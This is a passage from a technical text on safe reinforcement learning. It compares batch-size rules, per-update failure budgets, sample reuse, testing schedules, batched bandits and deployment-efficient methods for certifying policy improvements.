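As in conservative policy iteration, the gain is proportional to the step size and the penalty is proportional to its square. A step size of 1/L maximizes the guaranteed improvement, which is then ‖g‖²/(2L).

Now suppose that, with probability 1 − δ, the estimate is off by at most e = c/√N, where c depends on δ. If the estimated gradient is longer than e, the inequality becomes

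improvement ≥ η‖ĝ‖(‖ĝ‖ − e) − (L/2)η²‖ĝ‖²

The best step size falls to (1 − e/‖ĝ‖)/L, and the guaranteed improvement falls to (‖ĝ‖ − e)²/2L. If the error is as large as the gradient, the direction is uncertain and no step is guaranteed to improve the policy. With a fixed batch size, the method has to stop once the gradient is shorter than c/√N.

A larger batch always raises the guaranteed improvement, but each extra trajectory adds less. Treating ‖ĝ‖ as known, the improvement per trajectory is highest when the error is half the length of the gradient, which happens at

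N = 4c² / ‖ĝ‖²

The best step size is then 1/(2L), half of what it would be with an exact gradient, and the guaranteed improvement is ‖ĝ‖²/(8L), a quarter of what an exact gradient would give.

Halving the gradient therefore quadruples the batch and cuts the guaranteed improvement to a quarter, so the guaranteed improvement per trajectory falls to a sixteenth. Near a smooth optimum, the gradient shrinks towards zero and the batch grows without limit. In the most favourable case, where the performance curve bends as sharply as L allows, each update closes at least a quarter of the remaining gap to the optimum. If each update closes exactly a quarter, each batch must be a third larger than the last. After ten such updates, about 6% of the gap remains and the batch is 18 times its original size.

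#### Per-update risk and the lifetime budget

The failure probability of Papini and colleagues applies to each update. Their general result uses Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only a limit ν² on the variance of the gradient estimate from one trajectory. It gives c = ν/√δ, so that

N = 4ν² / (δ‖ĝ‖²)

The required batch size here is proportional to 1/δ, so dividing a lifetime budget equally among K updates makes every batch K times as large. With a two-sided Hoeffding bound, dividing it among a hundred updates would make each batch only about 2.25 times as large. But Hoeffding's inequality requires each estimate to be bounded, and under a Gaussian policy a rare action can produce an arbitrarily large estimate.

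The table gives illustrative numbers for ν² = 10 and a discount factor of 0.95. Papini and colleagues calculate L as

L = (R / (1 − γ)²) × ( 2γψ² / (1 − γ) + κ + ξ )

where ψ, κ and ξ limit how sharply the logarithms of the action probabilities respond to the parameters. Setting all three to 1, and R to 0.05 so that returns stay between 0 and 1, makes L equal to 800.

| Length of gradient | Batch, δ = 0.05 for this update | Batch, 0.05 shared by 100 updates | Guaranteed improvement |
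|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 80,000 | 0.00016 |
| 0.5 | 3,200 | 320,000 | 0.00004 |
| 0.1 | 80,000 | 8,000,000 | 0.0000016 |

At a gradient length of 0.5, raising performance by 0.1 at the guaranteed rate would take 2,560 updates and about 8 million trajectories. Dividing a lifetime budget of 0.05 among those updates would raise the total to about 21 billion trajectories. The real improvement per update may be far larger than the guaranteed improvement, but the method uses the guaranteed improvement to set its step size and batch size.

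An operator who does not know the number of updates in advance could use the shrinking series from the section on extra tests, which gives the jth update δ/(j(j + 1)). That series required little extra data under Hoeffding's inequality, but under Chebyshev's it makes the hundredth batch 10,100 times as large as a batch at the full δ.

The batch formula is also circular, because it depends on ‖ĝ‖, which the operator learns only after collecting the batch. The error bound holds for a batch size fixed beforehand. An operator who keeps adding trajectories until N is large enough for the gradient measured so far is looking at the data repeatedly, and needs a bound that allows for this. The operator can avoid the problem by setting each batch size from the previous update's gradient, but the batch will sometimes be too small for any guaranteed step.

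#### Compared with a safety test

These methods need no separate test set. They use the same data to choose the direction of the update and to guarantee its improvement, whereas Thomas had to use separate data for each. The error bound here covers the whole gradient, so it holds for any update direction. But this means ν² sums the variance over all the parameters, so a policy with many parameters tends to need larger batches.

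The operator also has to know L and ν² beforehand. The guarantee fails if the assumed values are too low, and the steps are needlessly short if they are too high. A safety test that uses a concentration inequality doesn't require knowing L or ν².

#### When a small gradient is misleading

A policy can be far from optimal even when its gradient is small. Kakade and Langford give the example of a chain of 50 states with the goal at one end, where two of the three actions lead away from it. A policy that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. Until it does, every sensible estimate of the gradient is zero.

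In their other example, which has two states, learning in one state makes visits to the other rarer. The share of time spent in the second state falls from one in five to about one in ten million, and performance stays on a plateau well below the best possible. The batch rule would require enormous batches on such a plateau, as it does at an optimum. Kakade and Langford's remedy is the wide restart distribution, which brings the system to the neglected states directly.

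*History-Gradient Aided Batch Size Adaptation for Variance Reduced Algorithms* (2019) uses a similar batch rule, with smaller batches while gradients are large, but only to speed up learning. On four simulated control tasks, averaged over 20 runs, the adaptive versions of two algorithms learned much faster than the originals, especially at the start. So the rule can be useful in practice even where the guaranteed improvement is tiny, though the experiment did not test its safety.

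### Shorter steps and reused data

The methods above collect a fresh batch for each update. Another option is to collect less new data per update, reuse the last few batches, and take a smaller step so that the old data remain relevant.

*Generalized Policy Improvement Algorithms with Theoretically Supported Sample Reuse* (2022) makes this trade-off explicit. An ordinary algorithm collects Bn samples for each update. The generalised version collects n, combines them with earlier samples, and then recalculates how far each update may move the policy. The paper gives generalised versions of PPO, TRPO and VMPO.

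A simple calculation shows why this can help. Suppose the new policy may lie at an average distance of at most D from the policies that gathered its data. With one fresh batch, the step can be D. With B equally weighted batches and equal steps of length d, the new policy can be up to d from the latest data policy, 2d from the one before, and so on up to Bd. The average is d(B + 1)/2, so d can be at most

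2D / (B + 1)

With B = 4, each step is 0.4 times as long, but the system takes four steps in the time it takes to collect one full batch, so it can move 1.6D in total instead of D. The total stays below 2D for any B, so reuse can at most double the speed by this calculation. The updates also come more often, so the system can react sooner to what it learns.

The PPO version, GePPO, first appeared in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization with Sample Reuse* (2021). According to *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues, 2026), GePPO recalculates the advantages of old actions for the current policy, which takes extra computing time. It also adjusts its learning rate to the distance between the current policy and the policies that gathered the data.

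#### How much reuse helps

Montenegro and colleagues tested a simpler form of reuse. They kept the amount of new data per round the same and added data from the preceding rounds without recalculating the advantages. The minibatch size also stayed the same, so the versions with reuse made proportionally more parameter changes per round. The table gives the average final return over ten runs on three simulated robots, with data from every round weighted equally.

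| Data used in each round | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current round only | 2,430 | 2,530 | 4,330 |
| Current round only, four times as many passes | 682 | 1,190 | 4,840 |
| Last 2 rounds | 3,350 | 3,240 | 5,560 |
| Last 4 rounds | 3,740 | 3,220 | 5,960 |
| Last 8 rounds | 3,650 | 2,130 | 5,870 |

Making four times as many passes over only the new data ruined the result on two of the robots, so the benefit of reuse comes from the added data, not just the extra computation. With data from eight rounds, Hopper did worse than without reuse. Training made 2,560 parameter changes per round instead of 320, and only 8 of the 64 samples behind each change were new. Montenegro and colleagues suspect that outdated advantages, too little new data and growing distances between the policies all contributed.

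When they instead held the number of parameter changes constant and enlarged the small batches, reuse still helped. Four rounds were usually enough, and eight added little.

They also tried weights whose denominator is the average of all the policies in the window. These weights solve the pooling problem from the previous section, where adding the first policy's data to the 0.75 policy's nearly quadrupled the standard error. Pooling the same data with these weights gives a standard error only about 1% below that of the newer data alone. In the robot experiments, neither kind of weight was consistently better.

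The proof of Waudby-Smith and colleagues no longer applies if a safety test uses the averaged weights, because each weight also depends on later policies, which the same observation may have helped to choose.

#### Which guarantees survive

Montenegro and colleagues also derive a lower bound on improvement for reused data. It subtracts one penalty for the distance between the new policy and the earlier ones, which the update can reduce by taking a shorter step. A second penalty, for outdated advantages, is

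(4R(1 + γ) / (1 − γ)) × (average distance between the current and earlier policies)

where R is now the largest absolute reward, and each distance is taken in the state where the two policies differ most. The update cannot reduce this penalty, because those policies have already run. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and an average distance of only 0.01, it is about 8, while the largest possible return is 100. An update would need an estimated gain of more than 8 before the bound guaranteed any improvement at all.

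The bound also has no failure probability, either for a single update or for a run. It applies to exact averages, whereas the algorithm uses sampled data and estimated advantages. PPO replaces the formal limit on the step with *clipping*, a rule of thumb that removes the incentive to change action probabilities beyond a set ratio but does not prevent larger changes. The theory supports keeping the policies in the window close together, but it does not certify the updates that these algorithms make. Nor do the returns in the table, since a run can include many harmful updates and still end with a high average.

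An operator who wants a lifetime guarantee therefore has to add a safety test and run it before every update, because each new policy serves real users while it gathers the next data. Frequent short steps then require much more data per test. Suppose reuse with B = 4 turns 25 updates into 100, each 0.4 times as long and with 0.4 times the gain. With a rising baseline and Hoeffding's inequality, certifying the smaller gain takes 6.25 times as much data, and splitting a total error probability of 0.05 across 100 tests instead of 25 adds another 22%. Each test then needs about 7.6 times as much data, although the system collects only a quarter as much between updates.

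## What waiting costs, and how few updates are enough

Testing less often saves data and failure budget, but visitors keep getting the old policy in the meantime. The *cost of delay* is

(gain of the better policy) × (trajectories run under the old policy)

On the advertising site, a policy that doubles the click rate increases return by about 0.0038 per visitor. The small company, with 25,000 visitors a week, loses 95 units of return, or 1,900 clicks, for each week it delays.

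Part of the delay is unavoidable, because no test can certify a gain before it has enough data. With Hoeffding's inequality and accumulated data, that company had to wait about twelve weeks and lost some 23,000 clicks as a result. A schedule can lengthen the delay by making the operator wait for the next test, or by dividing the budget among so many tests that each one needs more data.

Waiting also delays later updates, because data from the old policy are less useful than data from its replacement for judging policies that are better still. In the ten-decision example, the first policy performs at 0.5, an intermediate one at 0.75 and the best one at 1. If the intermediate policy arrives 1,000 trajectories late, the direct loss is 250. For certifying the best policy, those 1,000 trajectories from the first policy are worth only about 17 from the intermediate one, so the second update also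 comes almost 1,000 trajectories late and nearly 250 more is lost. Thomas and colleagues credit this effect for Daedalus2's lead over a single update on the same amount of data. The additional loss is small if successive policies are close together.

### Comparing schedules

The simplest schedule tests after every β trajectories. An operator can also test each time the total data doubles, or only when the training data predict a pass. We calculated the comparison below ourselves, and it has not been published elsewhere.

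In a run of 12,800 trajectories, testing every 100 trajectories gives 128 tests, while testing at 100, 200, 400 and so on up to 12,800 gives 8. If a lifetime budget of 0.05 is divided equally among k tests, and each test uses the accumulated data and Hoeffding's margin, the data needed to certify a given gain are proportional to ln(k/0.05). This is 7.85 for 128 tests and 5.08 for 8, so the frequent schedule needs about 1.55 times as much data for the same margin.

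The drawback of doubling is that an update can take up to twice as long as necessary. If the data become sufficient just after a test, the next test comes only when the total has doubled.

The table shows when each schedule first reaches a margin no larger than the candidate's gain. It assumes that the candidate is available from the start and that every trajectory goes to the test set. It ignores importance weights and lucky early passes.

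| Gain | Update, testing every 100 | Update, doubling | Cost of delay, every 100 | Cost of delay, doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2,500 | 1,600 | 100 | 64 |
| 0.028 | 5,100 | 6,400 | 143 | 179 |
| 0.02 | 9,900 | 6,400 | 198 | 128 |
| 0.019 | 10,900 | 12,800 | 207 | 243 |
| 0.015 | none in this run | 12,800 | 192 | 192 |

Neither schedule is always better, and a small change in the gain can change which one is. At a gain of 0.02, doubling needs 6,344 trajectories and has a test at 6,400, but at 0.019 it needs 7,029 and the next test isn't until 12,800.

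Doubling is slightly faster on average. If the point where the data suffice is equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests on a logarithmic scale, doubling overshoots it by 44% on average, while the frequent schedule always needs 55% more data, so doubling is faster in about 63% of cases. Increasing the total by half each time does better still. It needs 13 tests and 10% more data than doubling, but it never overshoots by more than 50%, and the average delay falls from 1.44 to 1.35 times the data that doubling needs.

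These figures assume that each test gets its own share of the budget, which is necessary when testing a series of new candidates. An operator who keeps testing the same candidate can instead use the mixture bound from the section on extra tests and check the result after every trajectory. At 10,000 trajectories, the mixture bound's margin is 0.014, compared with 0.016 for a test that gets one of 8 equal shares.

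If each test uses only the data gathered since the previous one, doubling is clearly better. On the frequent schedule, every test has 100 trajectories and a margin of 0.198. Under doubling, the batches grow to 6,400 trajectories, and the margin falls to 0.020 by the last test. A candidate with a gain of 0.05 needs about 1,015 trajectories in one batch, which doubling first provides in the batch of 1,600 that ends at trajectory 3,200. On the frequent schedule, the candidate's chance of passing any one test is never more than about 1%.

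If a candidate passes at 6,400 trajectories and the total keeps doubling, the next test comes at 12,800, even if a much better candidate is available immediately. To avoid this delay, the operator can restart the schedule at 100 trajectories after each acceptance. With at most five acceptances, this makes at most 48 tests, and each needs about 35% more data than it would if there were only 8.

#### Testing only when a pass is likely

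The candidate search in Daedalus already predicts the result of the safety test, so an operator could skip any test the candidate will probably fail. A skipped test uses none of the budget if the prediction is based only on training data, but checking the test data first would count as a look.

Suppose the operator gives the jth test a share of 0.05/(j(j + 1)) and the candidate's gain is 0.02. The candidate then needs about 4,600 trajectories if it passes on the first test, 6,000 on the second and 6,900 on the third. Doubling needs about 6,300. Prediction therefore requires fewer trajectories than doubling if the operator needs only one or two tests, and it also avoids waiting for a fixed date. But the prediction relies on the smaller training set, where the average return has twice the standard error of the average in the test set. The operator may therefore waste a share of the budget by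 testing too early or prolong the delay by testing too late.

### Few batches in bandit problems

A separate body of theory concerns how rarely a system can update without losing much total return. The measure of loss is *regret*, the return the system gives up by not using the best policy from the start. Regret includes losses from delay and from trying inferior options.

The simplest setting is the *bandit problem*, in which the system repeatedly picks one of several options and there are no states. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) studies two medical treatments and T patients, who arrive in M batches. In each batch before the last, half of the patients get each treatment. A statistical test then compares the two, and if one is clearly better, all the remaining patients get it. If no test has found a clear winner before the last batch, the patients in that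 batch get the treatment with the higher average so far.

Regret depends heavily on the batch sizes. With a million patients and five equal batches, the first batch has 200,000 patients, and 100,000 of them get the worse treatment. If the treatments differ by 0.1, the regret is 10,000 before the first decision. Perchet and colleagues instead make the first batch small and let the later ones grow. The table gives the resulting worst-case regret, omitting constant and logarithmic factors.

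| Batches | Regret grows as | For a million patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | 2,700 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | 1,600 |
| 5 | T^(16/31) | 1,250 |
| No limit | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |

No choice of batch sizes can improve on these rates. For T patients, about log log T batches are enough to match the rate of updating after every patient. For a million patients, that is around four batches.

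This result is for the worst case over all possible gaps between the treatments. If the gap is large, a system with unlimited updates does much better than √T, and matching it takes about log T batches, or 14 for a million patients. Each batch multiplies the total number of patients so far by a constant, as in the doubling schedule. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends both batch counts from two treatments to any number.

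In simulations with normally distributed rewards, a gap of 0.1 and between 10,000 and 40,000 patients, five batches gave lower regret than UCB2, an established method that used about 50. Outside this range, UCB2 usually had lower regret. But when each result takes six months, as in one trial that Perchet and colleagues discuss, UCB2 could need 56 batches, which would take 28 years, while their method would take a year and a half.

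An operator may not be free to choose the batches. In *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, Qiao and Wu (2026) let the environment set the update times. If rewards follow fixed distributions, the difficulty depends on the longest batch relative to all the data before it. As long as this ratio stays below a constant, the regret matches that of continuous updating up to logarithmic factors. When each batch doubles the total data, the ratio is 1 for every batch after the first. If one batch is nine times as long as everything before it, the worst-case bound is about three times as large.

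The low counts also depend on keeping data from earlier batches. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026) shows that if the system can carry only about log T bits from one batch to the next, near-optimal regret takes a number of batches roughly proportional to the number of options.

An advertising site also has information about each visitor, so the best option can differ between visitors. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) covers such problems and again finds a threshold of about log log T updates, above which batching does not fundamentally worsen performance. With fewer updates, even a method that knows how often the options are nearly tied cannot match continuous updating.

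### Few policy changes in reinforcement learning

When actions also affect later states, the system has more to learn and needs more updates. Bai, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost*, consider episodes of H steps with S states and A actions. Their method keeps two estimates of each action's value. It revises one after every episode but chooses actions from the other, which it brings up to date only occasionally. The regret has the same order as that of ordinary Q-learning, the method they start from. Over K episodes, the number of changes is on the order of

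H³SA × log(K/A)

where a change means a new action in one state at one step.

The number of updates is small only compared with the length of a very long run. For 20-step episodes, the published settings update an action's value on each of its first 4,000 or so visits, then each time its visit count grows by another 0.12%. Over four million visits, that comes to nearly 10,000 updates.

Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost*, reduce the dependence on the length of the run. They count each replacement of the policy as one change, however many actions it affects. Their method begins with all possible deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same situation. It then works in stages of increasing length, fixed in advance, and after each stage it removes the policies that the data show to be inferior.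 For a million episodes, the stage lengths are about 2,000, 63,000, 356,000 and the remaining 579,000. The regret still grows as √T, where T is now the total number of steps, and the number of policy changes grows as

HSA × log log T

Qiao and colleagues prove that no method with √T regret can use fewer changes, apart from a constant factor. Any method whose regret grows more slowly than T still needs about HSA changes. They also give a method that uses about that many, but its regret grows as T^(2/3), the same rate as with two batches in the bandit problem.

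At T = 100,000, log T is about 11.5 and log log T about 2.4, so the improvement is roughly fivefold. The other factor, HSA, is often much larger. It is 640 for the ten-step 4 × 4 gridworld, yet Daedalus2 found near-optimal policies there with only 14 tests. These results do not conflict, because the theory covers the hardest problem of a given size and a system that starts with no useful policy and uses only deterministic ones. Daedalus2 started from a reasonable policy that already tried different actions.

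The staged method is also hard to run because, as written, it checks every remaining policy, and the gridworld starts with about 10⁹⁶ of them. In larger problems, methods have to describe states by features. *Logarithmic Switching Cost in Reinforcement Learning beyond Linear MDPs* (Qiao, Yin and Wang, 2023) uses a doubling rule for one class of such problems, so that the number of policy changes grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes and in proportion to H and the number of features. *A Tutorial* (2025) notes that the algorithms in current use still change their policy almost as often as they collect data.

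### Few deployments with large batches

Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020), in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*, count how many different policies a system uses to gather data, and call a system *deployment-efficient* if it needs only a few. Their algorithm, BREMEN, trains several models of the environment on all the data gathered so far, then improves the policy inside those models. It starts each round from an imitation of the policy that gathered the latest data, and limits how much each step can change the policy, to keep the new policy out of situations the models predict badly.

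On four simulated robots, BREMEN learned successful policies from scratch in 5 to 10 deployments, each with 100,000 or 200,000 steps of data. Other methods often made hardly any progress with the same limit on deployments. Without that limit, the widely used algorithm SAC learned from substantially less data than BREMEN, but it changed its policy after every step, which meant 100,000 to 500,000 deployments. All of the extra data BREMEN needs comes from policies that are not yet good.

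BREMEN has no safety test. If it ran ten tests with a total failure probability of 0.05, each would need only 1.8 times as much data as a single test at that probability. The small number of trajectories is a bigger obstacle. A full episode on these robots lasts 1,000 steps, so a batch of 200,000 steps may hold only 200 trajectories. Even without importance weights, each of the ten tests would have a Hoeffding margin of 0.115 with 200 trajectories.

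Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, turn the idea into a formal problem. The system has to find a near-optimal policy in as few deployments as possible, with a batch size N that it fixes in advance. In environments whose rewards and state changes depend linearly on d known features, the smallest number of deployments is on the order of

- dH if every deployed policy is deterministic
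- H, apart from logarithmic factors, if policies can randomise.

The number of deployments needed depends on H because a system cannot study the later steps of an episode until it can reach them. Huang and colleagues give the example of a treatment in several stages. If an early stage works badly, patients may drop out, leaving too little data on the later stages to choose a good policy for them. A randomised policy needs fewer deployments because it can explore many features at once.

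Without a limit on the batch size N, one deployment would be enough. The system could choose actions at random and evaluate every possible policy with importance weights, but N would have to grow exponentially with episode length. Huang and colleagues therefore allow N to grow only polynomially.

Within that limit, a few more deployments can make the batches much smaller. For their deterministic method, the batch size that the proof requires grows as follows, where ε is the permitted shortfall from the best policy:

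| Deployments | Batch size grows as | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| 2dH + 1 | H⁹d⁶/ε⁴ | 16 times the batch |
| 6dH + 1 | H⁵d^3.6/ε^2.4 | 5.3 times the batch |

Tripling the number of deployments thus shrinks each batch by a factor of at least H⁴, so the total data needed also falls. Deployments beyond that help little. Huang and colleagues do not know whether this trade-off is the best possible.

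### Low total loss without certified policies

These theories limit regret or the number of deployments but do not certify each deployed policy. Regret of 1,000 over a million episodes is excellent, but a system could incur it by running ten worthless policies for 100 episodes each. A lifetime failure budget of 0.05 would limit the chance of deploying even one such policy to 5%.

The methods also deliberately deploy policies that may perform poorly. The Q-learning method of Bai and colleagues adds an uncertainty bonus to every value estimate, which steers it toward actions whose value is still uncertain. The deterministic method of Huang and colleagues explores an episode one step at a time and takes random actions in the steps it has not yet reached. A safety test would reject many of these policies, and the proofs do not hold without them.

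The difference between keeping regret low and passing a safety test is clearest in the last batch of Perchet and colleagues. Suppose the two treatments differ by 0.01, the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and each treatment has had 5,000 patients. The treatment with the higher average is then the worse one about 31% of the time. Choosing it is still the right way to keep regret low, because a mistake adds only 0.01 of regret per patient and further testing would add more regret than it prevented. The same data would fail a safety test, so the treatment would not change.

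The theory therefore addresses the delay but not the failure budget. It suggests that a system with growing batches loses little by updating rarely, as long as the environment is stable. An operator can then divide the failure budget among a few tests without losing much to the delay, but each test still needs enough data to certify its candidate. Huang and colleagues mention a version of their problem with a safety requirement but leave open how to define it.

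### Reviews and changing behaviour

Outside simulations, a policy that passes its statistical test often has to pass other checks too. Bai and colleagues point out that in medicine, each new treatment policy may need separate approval from experts. Recommendation systems can collect millions of data points in minutes, but Qiao and colleagues (2022) say that deploying a new policy often takes weeks.

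A slow review makes frequent testing less useful. Testing daily instead of weekly brings a pass forward by about three days on average, which matters little if a two-week review follows. If the review has a fixed cost, an update is worthwhile only when its gain per trajectory, multiplied by the number of trajectories it will serve, exceeds that cost. A gain of 0.02 over the remaining 6,400 trajectories is worth 128 units of return, so if the review costs 200 units, the operator should wait for a better candidate.

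Frequent updates, such as the daily retraining that Thomas and colleagues mention, work better in a changing environment. A doubling schedule suits it poorly because, if the first test comes after one week, the sixth comes after 32 weeks and the seventh after 64. By then, much of the data is out of date, and a policy that no longer suits the visitors may have been running for months.

Qiao and Wu show that when rewards can change arbitrarily, regret against the best fixed choice grows with the square root of the sum of the squared batch lengths, even if the system receives the results of every option. Over 12,800 rounds, this quantity is about 1,130 for batches of 100 and 7,400 for batches that double in length. The long final batches add almost no regret when rewards are stable, but they make the worst case 6.5 times as bad when rewards can change.

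An operator can update often and still test on a reasonable amount of data by using a moving window, such as the last 30 days. Over a year, with a total failure probability of 0.05, daily tests need about 28% more data than weekly tests for the same margin, or have a 13% wider margin on the same window. The window has to restart after a candidate passes, to avoid the bias that affects Daedalus2.

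The window also limits how small a gain the operator can certify. If the small advertiser's visitors change within a month, the advertiser cannot, under any schedule, collect the twelve weeks of relevant data needed to certify a doubled click rate with Hoeffding's inequality. The operator then needs a tighter bound, a candidate with a larger gain or a weaker guarantee.
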